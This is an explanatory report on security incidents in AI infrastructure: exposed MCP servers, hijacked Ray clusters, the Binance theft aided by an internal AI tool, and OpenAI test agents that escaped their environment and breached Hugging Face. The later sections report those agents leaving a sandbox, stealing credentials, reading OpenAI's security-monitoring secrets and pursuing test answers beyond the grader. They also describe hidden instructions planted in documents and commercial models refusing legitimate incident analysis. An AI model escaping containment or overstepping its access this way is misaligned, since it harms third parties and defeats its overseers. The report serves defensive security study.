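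Fly.io uses one type of credential for both jobs and separates them by permissions, which makes this kind of mistake easy. If Smithery had limited the credential to storing software, the same flaw would have exposed far less. LiteLLM later made a similar mistake when it gave an experimental tool an unrestricted GitHub token.

GitGuardian confirmed that the credential could run commands on a hosted server, and it saw an API key for a search service in one server's incoming traffic. It argued from this that an attacker could have collected keys belonging to thousands of customers. An attacker could also have changed what the servers sent back to AI models, perhaps by adding hidden instructions. GitGuardian's researchers did neither across the platform. The figure of 3,000 servers is therefore the number that one credential could reach, whereas Google's figure of 700 organisations comes from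 the investigation of a real theft.

GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the credential on 14 June and completed its fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) also reported none. Someone could have exploited it earlier without being noticed, but these findings give no reason to count Smithery's customers as victims.

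### What surveys of self-run servers found

A developer could avoid Smithery's risk by running an MCP server on their own computer, but would then have to protect the keys themselves. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, found tools that kept long-term API keys in ordinary text files, often with settings that let any user of the computer read them. Its examples include official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, and an unofficial one for the design service Figma. Some users also typed keys into a chat, and the AI application saved the conversation in a readable log.

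Trail of Bits found that some widely used software stored keys this way. It selected the tools it examined rather than sampling at random, so its findings can't show what share of servers do the same. The firm recommends using the encrypted credential stores built into modern operating systems.

Other servers are open to the whole internet. In *Do You Know Which AIs Your MCP Server Is Talking To?*, Cruz, of the security-ratings company Bitsight, searched for servers that would accept connections from strangers. Testing hundreds of millions of web addresses would have taken too long, so Cruz selected likely ones from clues such as "mcp" in the name. He tried the three most common locations at each address, completed the MCP greeting and asked for a list of tools. About 1,000 servers responded without requiring authorisation.

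Some of these servers were harmless, such as those that let AI applications read public documentation. Others offered strangers powerful tools, including one that could delete programs running on a company's computer cluster. Cruz inferred from the tools' descriptions what outsiders could do, and did not try to use the tools.

His count is a minimum, since it leaves out servers at unusual addresses and those inside company networks. The later scan by Zhou and colleagues implies about 3,200 servers without a login. The two scans used different methods, so the difference between their counts can't show how fast the problem grew.

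In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser of Trend Micro used an AI agent to search the published code of more than 19,000 MCP server projects for flaws. The agent reported 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass to remove obvious mistakes left just over 15,000. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287 from these, and another AI agent cut the sample to 438. They checked those by hand and confirmed that attackers could exploit 93.

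So about 4.1% of the sampled reports were genuine. Oliveira and Fiser applied this percentage to the number of projects and estimated that between 600 and 1,650 had exploitable flaws, with a central figure of about 770. But the 4.1% is a share of suspected flaws, and one project can have several. Applying it to the suspected flaws gives:

$$15{,}000 \times \frac{93}{2{,}287} \approx 610$$

That would be about 610 flaws, but in fewer projects, since the 93 confirmed flaws came from only 68 projects. The total would rise to about 1,000 if the last agent caught only 60% of the real flaws, which is the study's pessimistic assumption. Either way, the study suggests that hundreds of published projects are unsafe.

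It is weaker evidence of how many organisations are at risk, because many published projects may have few or no users. Oliveira and Fiser wondered whether MCP servers outnumbered their users. On the other hand, they did not count a missing login as a flaw, because most MCP servers have no login.

### The dispute over running commands

When an MCP server runs on the user's computer, the AI application starts it with a command and then exchanges messages with it through a channel called stdio. The official MCP development kits run whatever command the application supplies.

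In 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this makes MCP itself unsafe. If an application lets an outsider influence the command, the outsider may be able to run other programs on that computer and read its keys. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this an "architectural design decision" that every developer inherits from the kits. The company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and reported serious flaws in more than ten products, including LiteLLM. They also got a test server containing harmful code into nine of 11 MCP registries.

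OX Security wanted the kits to start only programs declared in advance, or only commands on an approved list. It argued that changing the kits once would protect all the products built on them.

Anthropic declined. OX Security reports that the company called the behaviour "expected", described the design as a secure default and said developers were responsible for checking what goes into a command. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post whose author promotes his own alternative, quotes a longer reply in which Anthropic defended the design as "a secure default". But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* attributes that phrase to OX Security and gives "expected" as the only word Anthropic had put on the record. Anthropic had issued no separate public statement at the time.

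The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project explains in its security policy that a malicious local server can already run any code, because the user has chosen to run the server. The kits therefore do not try to protect the application and the server from each other, and the project warns that stdio "is not a sandbox", meaning an enclosure that limits what a program can do. Anyone who wants that protection has to add it. Anthropic donated MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, so the protocol is no longer formally Anthropic's alone.

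Anthropic has a point that software for starting programs must be able to run commands, and that an application has a bug if it lets strangers choose those commands. But if developers of more than ten products made the same mistake, many others probably will too. A safer default in the kits would protect users of products whose developers never read the security policy.

However, OX Security's own tests cast doubt on one of its proposed fixes, a list of allowed commands in the official kits. Flowise, a tool for building AI workflows, already had a similar restriction, and according to flyingpenguin, the researchers quickly got around it. If the list in the official kits failed in the same way, every product that relied on it would be affected. Starting only programs declared in advance looks more promising, although it would make the kits less flexible.

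OX Security's estimate of "up to 200,000" vulnerable installations should be treated as an upper limit, because an installation is at risk only if an outsider can influence the command, which depends on the surrounding application. The company's figure of more than 150 million downloads is even less informative since, as with LiteLLM, downloads far outnumber users.

### Hosted and self-run servers

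A hosting company concentrates credentials, but it can also repair every server it runs. Smithery fixed its flaw in two days, and its customers didn't have to install anything. Nobody can centrally fix the 1,000 open servers that Cruz found, so each owner has to notice the problem and add a login.

A break-in at a self-run server usually exposes fewer people. The thief may get the keys of only one person or company, and has to break into the next server separately. That advantage shrinks when the servers share a flaw, because a thief can then automate the attack.

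GitGuardian describes a third arrangement, in which the company that already holds the data runs the MCP server. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, does this. An AI application can connect to Sentry directly, so the customer doesn't have to give a Sentry key to a separate hosting company. This is probably the best choice where it exists, but some concentration remains, because an AI application connected to ten such servers may still store tokens for all ten.

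For other services, the choice depends on who would maintain the server. A company with security staff can run one inside its own network, with narrow permissions and no access from the internet. A small firm that would install a server and then neglect it may be safer with a good host, provided it gives the host only the access the job requires.

### What MCP's authorisation rules change

MCP added support for OAuth 2.1, the latest version of the authorisation standard, in March 2025. Trail of Bits notes that a server using it properly can obtain short-lived tokens with narrow permissions instead of keeping a permanent API key. When GitGuardian published its Smithery findings that October, most MCP servers still used static keys to reach outside services. Authorisation also remained optional in the version of the MCP specification that Cruz quoted.

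The rules have since become stricter about where a token works. Corgea's *MCP Security Best Practices*, updated in August 2026, lists "audience-bound" tokens as part of the current model. Such a token names the server it is for, and other servers should reject it, so a malicious server that receives a user's token can't use it to enter a different MCP server.

Audience binding limits the damage one stolen token can do, but a service like Drift would still store tokens. The rule covers the token that an AI application presents to an MCP server. If that server then needs the user's Salesforce records, it needs another token from Salesforce and has to store it. The thieves in the Drift case used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce, where they were valid, so audience binding would not have stopped them.

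Restricting the internet addresses from which a token can be used would have been more effective. Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a published set of addresses. The thieves used other addresses, so a customer that accepted Drift's tokens only from the published ones would probably have blocked the thieves.

Cloudflare recommends such restrictions and now replaces the secrets for its connected services every week. This limits how long a stolen secret works, but it helps much less while the intruder is still inside the supplier's systems and can copy each new one. According to Mandiant, the intrusion at Drift lasted more than five months, from 22 March to 5 September.

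## Orchestration software: Ray, workflow builders and Binance's AI tool

Unlike the thieves who robbed Drift's customers, who had to steal tokens first, someone who takes over orchestration software may not need to steal anything beforehand, because the software already runs programs and uses credentials for its owner. Attackers have hijacked AI computing clusters this way since at least 2023. In October 2026, an internal AI tool also played a part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, although most of that attack relied on older methods.

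### Why this software needs broad permissions

Suppose the travel company retrains a model every night to predict which flights customers will cancel. The job needs 16 GPUs spread over several computers. The orchestration software copies the company's program to each computer, starts the copies, restarts any that crash and saves the finished model. It must therefore be able to run any code the engineers write, on any computer in the cluster. The program also needs the password to the booking database and permission to save files in the company's cloud storage.

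The software can't easily distinguish a useful program from a harmful one. Engineers may submit new code several times a day, and a system that ran only approved programs would slow them down badly. So anyone who can submit a job can use the GPUs and read any secrets available to jobs on those computers.

Workflow builders, which connect models to company data, usually need less hardware but more credentials. A workflow that answers customers' emails has to read the mailbox, search the customer database, call a model and send the reply. The builder stores a credential for each of these steps, often for many workflows.

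### Ray clusters open to the internet

Ray is an open-source program that spreads AI work over many computers. Developers use it to train and tune models and serve them to users, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, expected owners to run it on private networks, so Ray accepted jobs without a login. If an owner accidentally connected a Ray cluster to the public internet, it would accept jobs from strangers.

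In March 2024 the security company Oligo Security disclosed that attackers were already using such clusters, in a campaign it called ShadowRay. MITRE's *ShadowRay* dates the first activity to September 2023 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical companies among the targets. Attackers had controlled some computers for at least seven months. Oligo's report counted hundreds of companies whose clusters were open to attack. This figure is better than VentureBeat's claim that the flaw had let attackers exploit thousands of companies, because Oligo did the research.

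A second campaign, by different attackers, came to light in November 2025. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), also from Oligo, reported that it might have been running since September 2024. By then the number of Ray servers visible on the internet had grown from a few thousand to more than 200,000. The report also gives a figure of 230,000 and in one place calls the growth tenfold, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand.

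These figures are not victim counts. Some of the servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to observe attackers, and Oligo confirmed only that "a portion" were vulnerable or already compromised. One company can also own many servers. Still, the growth suggests that publicity about the first campaign did not persuade enough owners to disconnect their clusters.

### What the attackers took

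The attackers mostly took computing time, which they used to mine cryptocurrency. They looked for clusters with expensive GPUs such as Nvidia's A100, which Lumelsky and Elbaz said cost $3 to $4 an hour to rent. Suppose a thief used eight of them for a 30-day month:

$$8 \times 24 \times 30 = 5{,}760 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

The owner would lose about $17,000 to $23,000. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand active machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers often left part of a cluster's capacity free, which made them harder to notice. Rival groups also fought over the same machines and sometimes shut down the owners' work.

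Some owners also had credentials stolen. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that the attackers had copied a password that gave full control of a live product's database. Many of the hijacked machines also contained cloud credentials and security tokens.

The evidence that attackers stole models is weaker. They could have copied companies' private models from some machines, and one server gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. Oligo showed that these files were accessible but did not show that anyone took them. But an intruder who wanted models more than computing time would have had the same access.

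The attackers also used hijacked clusters to flood websites with traffic and to find and infect other clusters. The campaign could therefore cascade, but only to clusters that were already open. Closing the accounts that distributed the malicious code did not stop it for long. GitLab, a code-hosting site, removed the attackers' account on 5 November, and by 10 November they had moved to GitHub. When GitHub removed them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours.

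### The dispute over Ray's missing login

Anyscale disputed that the missing login was a flaw. Techzine reported that the company had fixed four other vulnerabilities but left this behaviour alone because owners were not supposed to expose Ray to the internet. Ray's maintainers published guidance that owners must enforce security outside the cluster, and Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster is open. Anyscale's paid service was not affected.

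Lumelsky and Elbaz argued that this endangered users. Many did not follow the guidance, and the latest version of Ray contained no fix. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the hijacked clusters are good evidence that many owners either missed the warning or misjudged their networks.

This resembles the dispute over running commands in MCP. In both cases the developers could fairly reply that their software exists to run other people's programs. But the case for a safer default is stronger with Ray, because legitimate users could still have run any program they liked after logging in. They would have had some extra setup to do and a password to protect. A login would have kept out strangers who merely found the cluster online, though not a thief who had the password.

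### Langflow

Attackers have also exploited workflow builders. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a flaw in Langflow to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Langflow is an open-source program in which users build AI workflows by connecting boxes on a screen. The flaw let strangers run their own code on a Langflow server without logging in. Langflow's developers had already released a fix, and CISA gave US federal agencies three weeks to deal with the flaw.

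A Langflow server can store keys for the model providers, databases and other services that its workflows use. CISA's catalogue lists flaws that attackers are exploiting, but not whom they attacked or what they took. Trend Micro reported in June 2025 that attackers were using the Langflow flaw to install software that floods websites with traffic. The report is evidence that attackers hijacked machines, as with Ray, but it doesn't show how many stored keys they collected.

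### Five months of preparation at Binance

The attack on Binance began in June 2026. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, searched online for a developer tool and downloaded a version that contained malware. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets.

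In September the attackers approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at an invented company arranged several interviews, including a video call with its supposed chief executive. The engineer then downloaded a coding test containing malware, which gave the attackers control of another computer.

On 20 October the attackers used this computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious program against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, before taking bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies. The withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview*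 (2026).

The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group it had also blamed for the theft of $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in 2025 (Condon, 2026, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*). *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Secret Service also blamed the group. President Trump said on the day of the FBI's announcement that it was not yet known whether North Korea was responsible, and North Korea denied responsibility. The account of the AI tool comes from Binance.

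By 3 November, companies and authorities had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or roughly 45% of the stolen money. Binance promised to cover all customers' losses, so the worst harm may fall on people who never used Binance. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of money for North Korea's weapons programmes.

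### What the AI tool added

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element in the attack was Binance's AI tool, not the attacker's access to AI. The other elements were a tampered developer tool, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, none of which required an AI model.

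Binance's timeline supports most of this argument. The attackers controlled an engineer's computer before they used the AI tool, and they used stolen credentials to run the program that took the money. At the start of the article, Constantin writes that they used the tool to take control of the wallets, but according to the timeline in the same article, it only helped them get from one engineer's computer to the systems of two colleagues.

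That step may still have mattered a great deal. Access to the wallet developers' systems brought the attackers closer to the signing service, and without the tool they would have needed another way in. They might well have found one, since they had already compromised two engineers by other means and were willing to spend months on the theft. The tool therefore seems to have made the theft easier or faster, but it may not have been necessary.

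Binance's use of AI may also have contributed less directly. On 28 November its co-chief executive, He Yi, said the company had loosened some employees' permissions during the year's push to adopt AI and would now tighten them, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). If the thieves used any of those permissions, which He Yi's statement doesn't establish, the way Binance introduced AI may have mattered as much as the tool itself.

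Segal mostly recommended ordinary precautions, such as having engineers run unfamiliar code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that they delete afterwards, and never on their work computers. Segal also pointed out that employees who fall for a fake interview have a reason to hide it, because reporting the malware means admitting that they were looking for another job. Companies could promise in advance not to punish them. Both measures cost little, and either might have stopped the September infection or revealed it before October.

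### Who may instruct the software, and with whose permissions

Binance's signing service and Ray both show that protecting keys and passwords is not enough if an attacker can send commands to the software without them. Binance said that the attackers did not obtain the wallets' private keys, the secrets that authorise transfers. They could instead make the service that held the keys sign transfers for them. Similarly, a stranger who submitted a job to an open Ray cluster could use its GPUs without learning any administrator's password.

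Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has permissions that the person instructing it lacks, and it uses them on that person's behalf without checking whether it should. Suppose the travel company gives its staff an AI assistant that can read every employee's files and change any of the company's programs. If the assistant acts with its own permissions rather than the user's, an intruder on a receptionist's laptop can use it to do things the receptionist isn't allowed to do.

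The company could instead make the assistant act with the permissions of whoever is asking. The same intruder could then reach only what the receptionist can. This is probably the better default for an assistant that people use during the day. It works less well for jobs that run overnight, when nobody is logged in, because the software needs a delegated token or its own account. It also gives little protection when the intruder controls the computer of someone with broad access, such as a senior engineer.

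The instructions may also come from the material an AI reads. *Record 8.4 Trillion Won Withdrawn, Was AI Used?*, a column by the South Korean lawyer Lee (2026), gives the example of an AI that summarises documents from business partners. One document might contain a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. If the AI follows it, whoever wrote the document has in effect become one of the AI's users. Lee argues that telling the AI to ignore such instructions is not enough, and that the surrounding system should limit what the AI can read and where it can send things.

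Lee wrote the column before Binance published its report, and guessed that the thieves had probably used AI hacking tools. Segal's account gives little support to that guess. But Lee's main point, that a successful login does not prove the work done afterwards is legitimate, fits the case well. The signing service needed a way to detect when a program running with valid credentials was doing something Binance had never approved.

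### Narrow permissions and their cost

The usual remedy is to give each workflow only the access it needs. Lee recommends separating permission to read from permission to change, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. The travel company's email workflow might draft refunds, for example, while an employee approves the payments. This protects the company's money if the model makes a mistake or an outsider tricks it, but reading the drafts takes the employee some of the time that the AI saved.

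Separate accounts also reduce the blast radius. Suppose the company has 20 workflows that each use three different credentials, or 60 in all. If every workflow runs under one account that can read them all, an intruder in any workflow gets 60 credentials. If each has its own account, the intruder gets three. The company then has 20 accounts to maintain. If an administrator spends half an hour on each account every three months, checking that its permissions are still right, that comes to 40 hours a year:

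$$20 \times 0.5 \times 4 = 40$$

These figures are invented, and 40 hours is little compared with the damage from a serious theft. The bigger problem is probably work that fails because a permission is too narrow. An engineer who has to wait a day for access will be tempted to ask for far more than the job needs, and a manager in a hurry may agree. He Yi's account of the AI push suggests that something like this can happen even at a company with billions of dollars to protect.

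Separate accounts offer less protection against an intruder who takes over the orchestration software itself, because the software has to start all 20 workflows. The company can limit the damage by keeping credentials in another system that releases each one only when its job runs. An intruder would then have to stay longer to collect them all, which gives the company more time to notice.

Separating teams that use Ray can also mean paying for more hardware, because Ray's maintainers tell owners to enforce isolation outside the cluster. Two teams that each need up to eight GPUs but are rarely busy at the same time might manage with 12 in a shared cluster, whereas separate clusters would need 16. At $3 to $4 an hour per GPU, running the four extra GPUs all year would cost between about $105,000 and $140,000. A company might reasonably pay this to keep a team that handles medical records apart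 from one that tests code from the internet, but not to separate two teams that use the same data.

A company can require a second person to approve rare and dangerous actions, such as changing the software that controls wallets. This helps only if an intruder can't easily control both people's accounts. The attacker who broke into LiteLLM used two engineers' stolen tokens to get around such a rule, and the Binance thieves took over two wallet developers' systems on the same day. If the approval had to come from a separate device that the company's AI tools and ordinary work computers can't reach, it would be much harder to fake, but urgent repairs would be slower.

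Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). Binance also plans to limit employees to the information their jobs require and to invite three outside companies to audit its security. Those audits should cover the permissions of its AI tools as well as its staff, since an employee with narrow access can still do a lot of damage through a tool with broad access.

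## A model hub breached: Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the model hub Hugging Face. They copied credentials, private code and a few datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any of the models it publishes. Two months earlier, criminals had spread malware through the hub without breaking into it, by publishing a fake copy of an OpenAI model.

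### What a model hub gathers

Most of what Hugging Face stores is public, so tampering is a greater risk than copying. The hub also stores private models and datasets and issues access tokens to its users. A read token lets a program download the user's private files. A write token also lets the program publish or replace files in the user's name, much like the stolen credential that attackers used to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM in March.

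Hugging Face also uses its own computers to run small applications for users, called Spaces, and to process uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. Its systems therefore constantly open files from strangers.

Many programs download from the hub automatically. Suppose the travel company uses a small open model to sort emails by language. The model may be too large to store with the company's code, so an engineer writes only its name, and a software library downloads it when the program first runs on a new machine. Cloud systems often create and delete machines several times a day, and each new one may download the model again. Unless the engineer has specified a version, the library downloads the latest, so anyone who can publish under the model's name can change what the company runs without anyone there approving it.

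### How the two companies discovered the intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents running on these models left their isolated test environment, searched the internet for solutions, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

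Most of the agents had already worked out the answer from the test's public code. They kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The agents were inside the production systems that serve Hugging Face's users from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend. Hugging Face noticed them with the help of an AI system that sorts security alerts. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which described an attack by autonomous AI agents. The company could not then identify the model behind them.

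OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research systems. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already rotated two of those credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

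OpenAI could have acted earlier. Its technical report says that an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they decided not to stop it. OpenAI paused its cybersecurity tests in early July after agents took over an internal service, then resumed them on 7 July. It has since started using a system to monitor the models' written reasoning, which it says would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

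Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the record of the attack with commercial AI models, but these refused much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. It estimated that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. A company that relies on one provider's model for emergencies should check beforehand whether the model will do this work.

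### What the agents reached

The agents got in through flaws in the system that processes uploaded datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its workers, the programs that do the processing. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to having deep access to several groups of servers.

They took far more credentials than customer data. The credentials gave access to databases, cloud accounts, the staff messaging system, Hugging Face's internal network and its private code. OpenAI's list also includes dozens of keys for other companies' services. The breach could have spread to those services through the keys, although OpenAI and Hugging Face have not reported that it did.

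The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. According to the summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. The names and files of all five suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. The agents also read some technical records of searches and copied some of the private test data into public datasets, where outsiders may have been able to see it.

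Four accounts on four other services were also affected, according to Forlini. One of the services was Modal, which rents out computing power for AI. Agents took over an application that a Modal customer had left open to the internet and used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was not breached. OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

Agents also gained extensive access inside OpenAI. On 19 July they took control of a research cluster and read 956 secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI says this was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and did not affect customer data or products. But these agents used a signing key that earlier agents had stolen days before and left where others could find it. They were able to use it because OpenAI had not yet noticed the theft.

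### Why altered models would have been worse

Hugging Face could rotate the stolen credentials and rebuild the affected servers. If the agents had replaced a popular public model, the company could have restored the original on its own site but not on the computers that had already downloaded the bad version.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. Suppose that a model gets a million downloads in a 30-day month, or 720 hours. The agents were active in Hugging Face's production systems for about 58 hours, counting from the first confirmed leak of production secrets to the last recorded action. If they had replaced the model at the start and nobody had noticed, the number of downloads of the altered version would have been:

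$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{720} \times 58 \approx 80{,}000$$

As with LiteLLM, the number of affected organisations would be far smaller than the number of downloads. But an intruder with enough access could alter many models at once.

Finding the victims would also be hard. Some older file formats allow a model file to contain code that can run when someone opens it, and security tools may detect that code. A change to the model's weights is harder to spot because the weights are only numbers, and an altered model could pass ordinary tests while giving bad answers in rare situations. Developers might also build new models from the altered one, which could spread the fault to products whose makers had never heard of the original.

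### The evidence against tampering

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had checked its published packages and ready-to-run container images and found them clean, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. By 27 July it had reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and said more firmly that the agents had affected no customer-facing models or packages.

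OpenAI's technical report supports this. It describes one attempt to change Hugging Face's code. On 13 July, agents modified a private repository and proposed merging the change into the main version, but it was never merged and never reached users. The agents also had no obvious reason to alter public models, because they wanted test solutions.

The record is incomplete, though, because Hugging Face could analyse only the actions it had recovered and deciphered most, not all, of the agents' hidden commands. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* also cautions that the absence of an unauthorised release doesn't prove that the intruder couldn't have made one. The agents could change the private repository, and they had also found write tokens for 14 user accounts in a public dataset. Anyone with those tokens could probably have replaced models that the accounts' owners had published.

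The agents therefore probably left public models alone, but this doesn't show that Hugging Face's defences would have stopped them from changing any, and for the 14 accounts the defences probably would not have.

### The fake OpenAI repository

On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) explains that the publisher had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. The repository also contained a program that installed an infostealer on Windows computers. This malware searched browsers, cryptocurrency wallets, the chat application Discord and other places for passwords and other private data. The repository had appeared among the most popular on the site before Hugging Face removed it.

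Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that the repository received 667 likes and more than 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, and quotes HiddenLayer as saying both figures were almost certainly inflated. heise online's *Infostealer on AI platform Hugging Face disguised as OpenAI repository* gives some of the evidence, reporting that the names of 504 accounts that liked the repository followed one pattern and another 153 followed a second. Together, these accounts made up 657 of the 667 likes, or about 98.5%.

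The attackers probably made many of the downloads themselves to push the repository up Hugging Face's ranking. A genuine download infected a computer only if the victim ran one of the malicious files on Windows. The number of infected computers may therefore be a small fraction of the 244,000 downloads, and it could be tiny if the downloads were as fake as the likes.

These attackers did not need special access to Hugging Face, since anyone can open an account and publish files. They exploited OpenAI's reputation and a ranking that made the repository look trustworthy. Their method could reach only people who chose the wrong repository, whereas an intruder who altered a genuine model could reach people who had chosen the right one and had no reason to check it again.

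### Signed models, private mirrors and short-lived tokens

If a developer signs a model before publishing it and keeps the signing key off the hub, users' software can reject a copy that an intruder has altered there. If the hub held the key, an intruder might sign the altered model too. Something similar happened in LiteLLM's second compromise, in October 2026, when the attacker took over the company's release system, which then signed the malicious version.

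Signatures are less useful against fakes. The publisher of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it with its own valid key. A company would have been safe only if its software required OpenAI's signature, and a person who mistook the repository for OpenAI's might not have thought to check the signature.

Specifying an exact version of each model is simpler. Hugging Face gives every version an identifier, and a program that requests a particular one won't automatically switch to a newer, altered version. This protects a company against changes to a model it already uses. It would not have helped anyone choosing the fake repository for the first time, because the malware was in the version they would have specified.

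A private mirror is a company's own store of approved models, which its programs download from instead of the hub. It is the only one of these measures that offers good protection in both cases. During a hub breach, the company's programs would keep using the copies it had already checked. If someone set up a fake repository, whoever approves new models would have to accept its model before the programs could use it. The protection is weaker if the mirror copies updates automatically or if engineers can still download directly from the hub.

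Storing a mirror of a hundred 50-gigabyte models would cost about $100 a month, at two cents per gigabyte. Review costs more because it takes engineers' time. At two hours per model, the first hundred take 200 hours, and every update adds to that. A company with a few models in important products should probably keep a reviewed mirror. A research team that tries 20 new models a week would find this a serious burden, and could instead test them on isolated machines that hold no valuable credentials.

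Short-lived tokens would have helped in July, but only at one stage. The 14 write tokens had leaked before the agents found them, and might have been useless by then if they had expired within a day or so. But once the agents were inside Hugging Face, they also collected temporary credentials from its servers and could have fetched new ones for as long as they stayed. Short-lived Hugging Face tokens would have helped the victims of the May malware even less, because that malware also looked for browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

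None of these measures would have fixed the flaws that let the agents in. To fix those, Hugging Face closed the paths that had let datasets run code and tightened the controls on its clusters. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution, and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response. It advised users to rotate their tokens and check their accounts for unfamiliar activity.

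### Whether the incident was underplayed or overstated

Some commentators thought the reaction was too mild. Schneier on Security argued that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. It asked why the US government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the incident to the Morris Worm, an experimental program that escaped its author's control and spread across the early internet in 1988. A prosecution would be difficult, because the main offences require intent and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, called the incident "the first true AI safety incident", according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

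Later findings gave this side more support. At OpenAI's request, two staff members from the AI evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at the company studying the agents' behaviour. They published their results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that about 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts suggested one or two. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

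Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the missed warnings in May and June and the 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July.

Several security specialists thought people were overstating the AI's importance. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, blames poor security at OpenAI, which took models trained to find flaws and tested them in an environment it had not designed to hold hostile code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the main lessons are old ones, namely to isolate anything that runs code and to watch the credentials that could turn a small break-in into a large one. It considers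 only the attacker's speed and autonomy new.

Horatau is probably right that better isolation and a quicker response would have prevented the attack. But many companies have similar weaknesses, and they have been relatively safe partly because skilled attackers are scarce and have to choose their targets. If agents can search for such weaknesses by the hundred over a weekend, ordinary mistakes become more dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* takes roughly this view, saying that the damage appears to have been limited but warning that the same abilities could enable much more harmful attacks.

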